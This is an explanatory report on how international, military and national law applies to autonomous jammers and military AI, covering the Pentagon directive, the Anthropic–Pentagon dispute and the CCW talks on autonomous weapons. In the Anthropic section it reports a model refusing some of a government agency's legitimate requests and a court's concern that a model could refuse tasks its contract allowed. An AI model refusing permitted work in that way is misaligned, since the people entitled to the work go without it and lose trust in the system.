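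A draft recommendation with a similar purpose, in slides published by the British trade association techUK, is that government users of jammers coordinate with aviation, maritime and radio authorities and work out the affected area in advance. Warning others about an autonomous jammer is harder because nobody knows exactly when it will transmit. The base could still announce the hours when automatic mode is on and the largest area the jammer could affect, but an enemy would read the announcement too.

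In spring 2026 the ITU's governing council also condemned attacks on civilian telecommunications infrastructure in Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, according to *Historic win* (Ata, 2026). The resolution, which the council adopted by consensus, focused particularly on damage to undersea cables. The council did not agree on a separate Iranian draft. The resolution did not settle what Article 48 allows, although jamming a receiver can have the same effect on a hospital as cutting a cable.

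The ITU's highest conference, which met in Doha in November 2026, apparently adopted no new rule on jamming. The priorities listed in IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) include AI and the resilience of satellite systems, but no such rule. Delegates elected new members of the Radio Regulations Board, including a Lithuanian, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). Russia is not on the list of states elected to the ITU's council for 2027 to 2030.

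### Agreements to prevent incidents

Radio law allows a government to complain after an incident. A few military agreements are meant to keep incidents from escalating, and one of them covers jamming directly.

| Agreement | Who takes part | Legal force and current status |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | United States and Russia, as successor to the Soviet Union | Binding; formally in force |
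| Dangerous military activities, 1989 | United States and Russia, as successor to the Soviet Union | Binding; apparently in force, with little public sign of recent use |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Navies around the western Pacific, including those of China, Japan and the United States | Voluntary; navies still refer to it |

The American and Soviet navies negotiated the 1972 agreement after years of dangerous manoeuvres and collisions. Under it, their ships "shall not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers, torpedo tubes" and other weapons at each other, but the text does not mention jamming. The agreement also provides for regular meetings where officers discuss incidents, so they can deal with a near miss professionally before it becomes a diplomatic matter. Britain and Germany have similar agreements with Russia, according to the European Leadership Network's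 *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016).

The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1989) requires each side to take measures to prevent its forces from interfering with the other's command and control networks if this could injure people or damage equipment. It defines interference as "actions that hamper, interrupt or limit the operation" of the systems that carry signals and information for controlling forces, which would include jamming a warship's command radio.

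The clause applies only in peacetime and only when the two sides' forces are near each other. Whether it covers radars is unclear. In the hypothetical crisis described earlier, an automatic jammer on a patrol aircraft blinded a coastal radar. The link that carried the radar's data to commanders might count as part of a command network, but the radar itself does not obviously carry signals for controlling forces. The agreement also leaves the right of self-defence intact. A crew that believed it was jamming a missile-guidance radar could rely on that right, even if its software had misidentified the signal.

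Article VI of the agreement allows personnel who detect interference to inform the other side if they think its forces are responsible. If the other side establishes that it is causing the interference, it must act quickly to stop it. The rules for lasers are stricter, because personnel who plan to use a laser that could cause harm must try to warn the other side first.

This procedure would be useful against an autonomous jammer only if the jammer's crew can receive the complaint and find out whether its own jammer caused the problem. To make that possible, the jammer needs to record when and on which frequencies it transmitted. The agreement names radio frequencies for contact between forces, including 121.5 megahertz for aircraft, and a jammer that blocked them would prevent the other side from reporting the interference.

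Speed is a harder problem. In the feedback model with k = 1.2, the exchange grows to 38 times its initial intensity in ten seconds. A radio call, a check of the records and an order to stop would probably take longer than that. This procedure could still end the jamming and explain what had happened before either government decided to retaliate.

The agreement took effect on 1 January 1990. Either side can end it with six months' written notice, and neither appears to have done so. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* still lists it. The agreement also created a joint military commission to meet at least once a year, but there is little public evidence that the commission still works. China is not a party, so the clause on command networks would not apply in a crisis between American and Chinese forces.

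Those forces do have the 2014 code, which naval chiefs approved in Qingdao, China. It recommends radio calls and standard signals for unexpected meetings, and advises commanders to avoid aiming weapons or fire-control radars at ships and aircraft they encounter. This could prevent some exchanges between automatic systems, since jammers respond to signals like those from fire-control radars. The code does not list jamming among the actions to avoid, and a navy that ignores the code does not violate a treaty.

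A dispute between Japan and South Korea shows how the code works in practice. In December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming a fire-control radar at one of its patrol aircraft, which South Korea denied. In June 2024 the two governments agreed to follow the code to prevent similar incidents, without settling who had been right about the radar. Reaching that agreement took more than five years, even though both countries are American allies and nobody had fired.

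## National rules and company limits

International law requires many states to review new weapons but lets each state set its own procedure. The American procedure is the best documented, and it is less strict for an autonomous jammer than for an autonomous gun.

### How the Pentagon reviews an autonomous weapon

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to approve some kinds of weapons but does not ban any. It does not apply to unarmed vehicles, mines or autonomous cyber tools. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous, so it must meet the directive's general standards but does not need senior review.

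An autonomous weapon that needs the review must pass it twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. An approved weapon must go through both stages again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to differ substantially from what the officials approved.

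At the first stage the officials mostly examine the design and plans. The weapon has to let commanders exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and account for risks to anyone who is not a target. It must finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. The department also needs a test plan that allows for enemy countermeasures, and a preliminary legal review.

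The second stage requires more than plans. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Trained operators must understand its controls and be able to switch off its functions. Lawyers must have completed their review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch calls a significant loophole. The group also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the department introduced the review, that no weapon had yet needed it. The department may not have been building such weapons, or the exemptions may have covered those it was building.

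### The exemption for electronic attack

One exemption covers "autonomous weapon systems used to apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets". Materiel means equipment, and non-kinetic force does not use projectiles or explosions. The clause does not name electronic warfare, but the 2012 version listed some forms of electronic attack as an example. A jammer aimed at a radar is therefore almost certainly exempt, provided its use also follows a separate directive on non-lethal weapons.

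| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and destroys radars by itself | Yes | Uses explosive force and is not a local defence |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while an operator supervises | No | Supervised local defence against equipment |
| The same gun with nobody able to stop it | Yes | Not supervised |
| Jammer that chooses which radars to disrupt, with nobody supervising | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

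The gun is exempt from the review only if it is supervised and used defensively, conditions that don't apply to the jammer. In the invented crisis described earlier, the coastal radar is equipment, so the patrol aircraft's jammer would have needed no senior approval. Nor would a jammer used against a radar that warns of nuclear missiles. The clause depends only on what the force does to the target, not on what the target's owner might conclude from it.

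The directive does not discuss effects on equipment that kill people, so it is less clear how it applies to them. A spoofer that leads a crewed aircraft into a mountain acts only on a receiver, but the result would be hard to call non-lethal. The directive provides for officials to document their reasons for using an exemption, before development and again before fielding, but it does not tell them to publish those reasons.

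An exempt jammer must still undergo realistic testing and a legal review, and it must allow appropriate human judgment. The tests must look for unanticipated "emergent behavior", which is relevant to software that learns. The limit on time and area is harder to apply to a jammer than to a gun, because a commander can confine the aircraft to a patrol zone but its transmissions will travel beyond it.

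The exemption removes a review by three senior officials, including the under secretary for policy, who is probably the most likely of them to ask how another government would react. The practical argument for it is that armed forces own many jammers and update them often, so sending every model to the top of the department might delay simple protective equipment. But a narrower exemption, for supervised jammers that defend the aircraft carrying them, would have prevented most of those delays.

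### Changes in 2026

The 2023 text may not be the latest. A June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In late July, Just Security was still calling for updated definitions. The deadline fell in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it or whether a new version would keep the exemption.

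The same report describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not announce. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a person starts each action (in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (on the loop). It says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI and describes serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement concerns present practice, so it does not necessarily contradict the doctrine's account of a possible future.

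On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners aim to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027 and to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. Setting up the command requires legislation, but if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. U.S. Southern Command, which runs US forces in Latin America, had already announced a smaller body with almost the same name in April (*SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

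The memo describes the new command's mission as building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Directive 3000.09 applies to every part of the department, so the command would have to follow it, though an organisation that exists to move fast might ask for waivers more often. Hegseth has also tried to shorten the approval process for weapons that bring down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). That guidance would matter a good deal for electronic warfare if it covers jammers.

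Some members of Congress want to put the requirement for human judgment into law, where the Pentagon could not change it alone. Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, according to Just Security. One was Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, whose office describes his two bills in *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*. The Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act would require "meaningful human judgment and accountability over the use of force". The other, introduced with the Republican Tom Cotton, would make the Pentagon assess how AI affects its troops' skills.

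The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a version of Kelly's measure in its draft of the annual defence bill, as Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft forbids using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which is close to the directive's own standard. The draft also bars using AI to launch nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association notes that it leaves out a proposed ban on using AI to target them.

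A committee draft becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Even if this draft became law, the term "lethal force" would not cover most jammers. Kelly's bill uses the broader term "force," which could include jamming because the directive treats electronic attack as a kind of force.

### Australia and the argument for lighter rules

By contrast, Australia's defence AI policy appears to put jammers under the same acquisition rules as autonomous weapons that kill, according to *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026), an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist* that criticises the policy. The author's company works on cognitive electronic warfare and would benefit from lighter rules.

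As the article describes it, the policy requires an AI system's outputs to be traceable to its inputs and holds individual defence officials accountable for what the system does. The article argues that nobody can meet this standard with a jammer that learns in the field, because its behaviour changes with every deployment, and that officials would protect themselves by refusing to deploy it. It proposes judging officials on how rigorously they tested the jammer and arranged its supervision, much as armies judge soldiers on whether they acted reasonably.

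The article illustrates the stakes with a 2025 exercise in Estonia, in which about ten operators with cheap drones put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day. The battalions lacked adequate equipment to detect and disrupt the drones. The exercise is evidence that armies need better electronic warfare, but not that Australian rules caused the shortage, because those rules did not apply to the battalions.

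Whether the standard can be met depends on what "traceable" means. An engineer may be unable to explain why a large neural network chose a particular response, but can much more easily record which signal arrived, which software version was running and what the jammer transmitted. In the simple form of Q-learning described earlier, an engineer can also read the table of estimates behind the choice.

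The contrast with the United States is also smaller than the article suggests. The article cites the US Army's decision in February to drop detailed specifications for electronic warfare equipment and invite companies to propose solutions to a broad problem. That changed how the Army buys equipment, but the Pentagon's directive still calls for technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", and the exemption for jammers does not remove this requirement.

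The article's strongest point is that jamming is reversible, so jamming something by mistake should do less harm than firing a missile by mistake. It acknowledges that a jammer can disrupt civilian communications. But switching the jammer off does not undo harm to civilians or a decision the other side has already made. Some jamming mistakes could be worse than a stray shot, especially if the jammer blinded a radar that warns of nuclear missiles.

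A quicker procedure would suit a jammer that protects its own aircraft from a missile better than a jammer that patrols a border for hours. Both are non-lethal in the ordinary sense, so a rule based only on whether a weapon kills would treat them the same.

Other governments have published less about their procedures. Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence calls for context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American standard, it does not specify how much involvement is required. China has no publicly known equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its 2021 position paper on military AI supports keeping weapons under human control, but the paper is a diplomatic document and does not show what a Chinese officer has to approve.

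### Privacy and military surveillance

The right to privacy is the main protection for people whom an army only watches, because the rules on weapons do not protect them. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy and correspondence. A state therefore needs a legal basis to watch people and should not collect far more than the purpose of the surveillance justifies.

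The European Convention on Human Rights allows surveillance that has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for aims such as national security. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted in principle that states may intercept communications in bulk, but ruled against Britain partly because no independent body had to authorise the interception beforehand.

AI puts pressure on these rules by reducing the labor that surveillance requires. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to work out one person's habits from their phone's location records. Doing this for a city of one million people would take one million hours, or 500 years at 2,000 hours a year. No agency would try, even if the law allowed it. Software might do it in days, which would leave the law as the only limit.

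The US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but gaps in American law have let agencies buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. People abroad have even less protection, because the United States maintains that the covenant does not bind it outside its own territory. The Senate's draft defence bill would not help them, since its ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals would cover only those in the United States. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) describes a separate proposal that would also prohibit only domestic mass surveillance.

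Newer laws written for AI mostly exclude armed forces. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor uses them. If an army lends its drone-video software to the police to watch a demonstration, the Act covers that use because the software is no longer used exclusively for those purposes.

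The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover national defence. It also lets states choose not to apply it to national security activities, on the understanding that they still respect human rights and democratic institutions. The right to privacy still applies in both cases, so a European citizen could challenge military surveillance under the European Convention on Human Rights.

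### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

With so few public rules, a company's terms of use can become the most specific limit on how an army uses AI. Anthropic tried to keep two such limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude, since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always forbade "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

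Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the concerns understandable but insisted that no supplier would ever hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use a law on essential industries to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

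Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, writing that he would not let a company "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had declared it a risk under two laws.

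| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend one designation during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Strikes down the other designation |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the first designation, 2–1 |

The judges issued the April order during the war with Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a limited financial loss to one company against a court interfering in how the Department of War obtained AI during a conflict.

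In California, the judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond first and had misused the law on supply chain risks. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge accepted that the department is free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

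The appeals court in Washington applied the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. Part of the disagreement is over how to read the law, which covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority took this phrase to include simply arranging or controlling the system, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

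Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell claimed that the September ruling "completely validates" the Pentagon's position. On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

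Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude. Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

### What a supplier can control

The Pentagon has a serious argument of principle. Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and an army cannot base its plans on a supplier that might change its terms during a war. But "all lawful uses" restricts the military only as far as the law does. No American statute specifically bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, which it can waive or rewrite.

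Anthropic's terms gave it less control than either side's public statements might suggest. The California order calls them "a purely contractual limit" that the company has no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic cannot directly see how the department uses Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. If an officer broke the terms, the company would probably learn of it from press reports, if at all.

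A supplier has more influence before delivery, through training. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the California judge found no sign of malice. Still, the case shows why an army might worry about a model that refuses legitimate work.

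Training Claude to refuse is an unreliable way to stop the uses Anthropic wanted to prevent, because a model can refuse a use only if it recognises it. If software sends Claude a request to rank 50 vehicles by military importance, the request looks the same whether an officer will study the list or a drone will attack the first vehicle on it. Mass surveillance can likewise consist of millions of requests that each look harmless.

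A supplier can also decline to sell, but this only stops the customer from using that supplier's product. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. In January he had already ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause, so a company that wants similar limits now has to persuade him to make an exception.

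None of this would have restrained an autonomous jammer. Anthropic's terms prohibited autonomous warfare only when it was lethal, and the Senate's draft makes the same distinction. A jammer that has to respond within a fraction of a second is also more likely to run specialised software from a defence company than a general language model. That company could control more than Anthropic did, because it builds the hardware. For example, it could build a transmitter that physically cannot transmit on the frequencies airliners use, and that limit would hold even if the company never learned where the customer took it.

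## International talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

A national rule applies only to the country that adopts it, and a rival has little reason to copy one that might slow its own forces. Governments have therefore spent more than a decade discussing shared rules for autonomous weapons, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write a text, without deciding whether it will be binding. Broader talks on military AI have taken place at the UN General Assembly, at a series of summits and between the American and Chinese presidents.

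### How the CCW works

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with few rules of its own. Its protocols set the limits, each for a type of weapon such as mines or incendiary bombs, and a country can join some protocols and not others. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, which shows that the CCW can restrict non-lethal weapons.

The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as the Associated Press explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. If each party had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Governments coordinate with their allies, so their objections are not independent, but the calculation shows why texts tend to shrink near a deadline. Negotiators often find it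 easier to delete a disputed sentence than to change an objector's mind.

A draft from December 2025 included a paragraph instructing states not to make, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September 2026, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some governments rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion, but neither tried to block the text because of it.

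The advantage of consensus is that the main military powers have accepted whatever passes. In the 1990s, supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines gave up on the CCW and negotiated a separate treaty. The 1997 text was much stronger, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. By early September 2026, 70 parties (55%) supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). That would be enough to call the conference, but it would probably also work by consensus.

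### What the expert group adopted

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS, is open to every party. From 2024 to 2026 its task was to formulate the elements of an "instrument", a word diplomats chose because it could mean a treaty or something weaker. The group, chaired by Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Both dates can be right because the chair had proposed that delegates "stop the clock" and continue that evening.

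In den Bosch later summarised the result for diplomats preparing the review conference. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements include a definition, prohibitions based on international humanitarian law (IHL), a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures to reduce risks and preserve accountability. The table compares the December draft (the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, 2025) with the result as reported by the chair, delegates and Human Rights Watch.

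| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Result in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator | Still based on capability, but excludes cases where people chose the specific target |
| Unlawful systems | No use if the effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with IHL |
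| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain if lawful use is impossible | Dropped |
| Human control | Needed to comply with international law, with due regard for ethics | Needed to comply with the law of armed conflict; ethics dropped |
| Learning during a mission | No significant change to mission parameters without a person, including through machine learning | Limits need more work, according to France |

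Most of the prohibitions in the December draft restate existing law by forbidding attacks on civilians and the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate. The rule about anticipating effects is more specific to autonomy. A commander who had no idea which receivers a jammer would disrupt could not easily satisfy it. But the rule covers effects "in attack", so the dispute over when jamming is an attack would come up again.

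Türkiye put several reservations on record before the report was adopted. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, it said that paragraphs worded with "must" only reflect obligations a state already has, and that the elements create no new ones. Governments can often accept a paragraph they dislike if they can read it as creating no new obligations, which helps explain how 128 parties agreed to a text that includes prohibitions.

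Under the December draft, commanders would exercise human control by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and by being able to deactivate the weapon in time. The chair said the final version still specifies how people exercise control and judgment, but Panama complained that some of the practical guidance was missing. Italy said people can exercise control "directly or indirectly", which could mean that setting a jammer to automatic before take-off counts as control.

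Türkiye also recorded its understanding that a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person has authorised, including to protect itself. This is one government's interpretation, but it would apply to a jammer that defends its own aircraft against a missile.

The rule on learning could have affected cognitive electronic warfare more than any other part of the December draft, but its effect would have depended on what counts as a mission parameter. A jammer that learns a new waveform while staying within limits on area, frequency band and power would change its mission parameters only if they include a list of approved responses. After the report's adoption, France named such limits among the subjects that were absent or needed more discussion. The United States said the group had also run out of time to agree when and how states should review modified systems.

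Human Rights Watch reports that the final text no longer includes references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had urged states to keep them. Without them, a jammer that learns has fewer international expectations to meet, though national rules like Australia's may still require its outputs to be traceable.

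### Whether the definition covers a jammer

The answer depends mainly on the words "weapon", "engage" and "lethal", which the December draft does not define.

A government could argue that a jammer is equipment and not a weapon because it carries no explosive. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons weakens that argument. It includes an exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which it would not need if systems that use such force could never be weapons. The directive does not bind anyone else, but the United States would find it awkward, given its own policy, to argue in Geneva that no jammer is a weapon.

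Electronic warfare equipment can also be part of a larger weapon. If a receiver locates a radar and passes the position to a missile, which attacks without anyone's approval, the receiver is one of the components that identify the target. In the final week, many delegations supported changing the wording from "functionally integrated" components to components that "operate together". South Africa said this would cover functions carried out as part of a broader set of systems, so the receiver and the missile might not need to be on the same aircraft.

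"Engage" is easier to apply to some jammers than others. A cognitive jammer that identifies a radar, chooses it from several and transmits at it has arguably identified, selected and engaged a target, but a transmitter that floods a band with noise whenever someone switches it on has not selected one.

The definition also excludes systems whose users have determined a "specific target" or "specific group of targets". The chair explained on the last day that a specific group is one that people have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the system picks its own targets. If jammers count at all, the definition would therefore cover one told to disrupt any missile-guidance radar, but not one told to disrupt the radar on a certain headland.

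Ireland and Brazil worried about the time that can pass between choosing a target and engaging it. If the crew picks the headland radar at dawn and the jammer waits until evening, the choice may be out of date. Several delegations wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also considered the timing or circumstances of the attack. China replied that armed forces have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that their users cannot know the moment of engagement in advance. In China's view, making that moment a condition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition.

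States argued longer over lethality. Under the December draft, a system still counts if someone uses it without causing deaths, for example to damage or destroy objects. At the end of August the chair suggested adding that the system engages its target "with lethal force", which Israel and Greece welcomed. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Belgium warned that this could exclude weapons without an inherently lethal or kinetic capability, such as cyber weapons. Canada preferred "force" alone. Denmark pointed out that IHL's rules on weapons do not include a lethality test.

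Japan thought the added words would do little harm because it read them as describing what a system can do, not what happens each time. New Zealand had said the day before that any such addition would have to be understood that way, according to another United Nations transcript. On the last day, the chair recorded that the definition depends on capability, whatever the system's purpose, and that a separate sub-paragraph deals with effects. When he presented the finished report, he did not say whether the added words had stayed in.

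The table shows how much the choice of words could matter for systems that act without a person's approval. Its classifications are interpretations, and another lawyer might classify some systems differently.

| System | If the force must be capable of killing | If any force is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofer that could lead a crewed aircraft into a mountain | Probably covered | Probably covered |
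| Jammer that makes attack drones crash | Arguable, since a falling drone can kill | Probably covered |
| Jammer that blinds a coastal radar | Probably not covered | Arguable |
| Receiver that finds radars for a missile that attacks by itself | Covered as a component | Covered as a component |
| Surveillance software that ranks targets for an officer | Not covered | Not covered |

The jammer that blinds a coastal radar started the chain of reactions in the invented crisis, yet it is among the systems the definition is least likely to cover. The definition suits the worry that machines will kill people without human judgment, but does much less to address machines that frighten a government without hurting anyone.

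### The case for a treaty and the case against

Support for negotiations has grown quickly. Thirty-nine parties backed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). In August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties ready to negotiate, and Human Rights Watch reported 70 a few weeks later. Six states outside the treaty also supported negotiations.

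Austria told the September preparatory meeting that technology leaves no time to wait and that different national interpretations could undermine international law. It argued that another round of discussion would not solve the problems the group had failed to solve in its last week. Bangladesh appealed to states' self-interest, saying that arms control is rarely an act of goodwill and that states accept limits when limits serve their security better than weapons do. The ICRC also wanted rules beyond existing law, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

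Russia told the same meeting that existing international law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It said these weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. It wanted the expert group to continue as a forum for discussion. Türkiye said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

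The official American statement in September was less categorical than the position that press reports often attribute to both the United States and Russia. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026, for example, said that both countries opposed new binding instruments and considered existing law sufficient. In its September statement, the United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings each year, smaller groups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It also wanted to clarify how IHL applies to these weapons, and it referred to developing an instrument without stating that it must be non-binding.

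Other governments were harder to assign to a camp. China supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. India favoured more deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology or creating parallel sets of rules, because states "inhabit different security realities". France was willing to negotiate, but would accept less if consensus required it. Switzerland wanted a binding treaty, perhaps combined with political commitments. South Africa also wanted negotiations, but opposed moving them outside the CCW.

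Much of this disagreement is about whether existing law is clear enough. Russia's position is strongest for a weapon that fires explosives, because everyone agrees that using one is an attack and that the rules of distinction and proportionality apply. It is weaker for a jammer, because governments have not agreed whether disabling a device without damaging it is an attack. If each state may decide that for itself, a commander cannot learn what the law requires from a statement that it "fully applies".

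Supporters of a treaty face a different problem, because a text that satisfies the 70 parties may not attract the states with the most advanced systems. A treaty without those states could still shape what other armies buy and what the absent states' allies are willing to do with them. It would do less to restrain two rivals in a crisis, since in the delegation game described earlier, a promise by one side did not help if its rival kept delegating.

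### The review conference

The parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations on rules to limit killing by machines without human control. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted the parties to finish a new protocol within a year. They argued in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that the expert group's report gave negotiators enough to start from.

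The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, with a weaker result. The expert group will spend two years elaborating an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The article, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, also reports that a majority wanted a binding agreement, which the United States and Russia opposed.

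The choice of verb may change little in the daily work, since diplomats will still have to argue over a text line by line. But it lets a government that dislikes treaties say it never agreed to negotiate one.

A News reports that the group will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the option of a binding instrument was "still open". A protocol would bind the states that joined it, while a political text would be non-binding, though governments could still cite it when another government ignored it. The two-year mandate postpones the main dispute without changing who has to agree, because any party can block a recommendation for a protocol as long as the group works by consensus.

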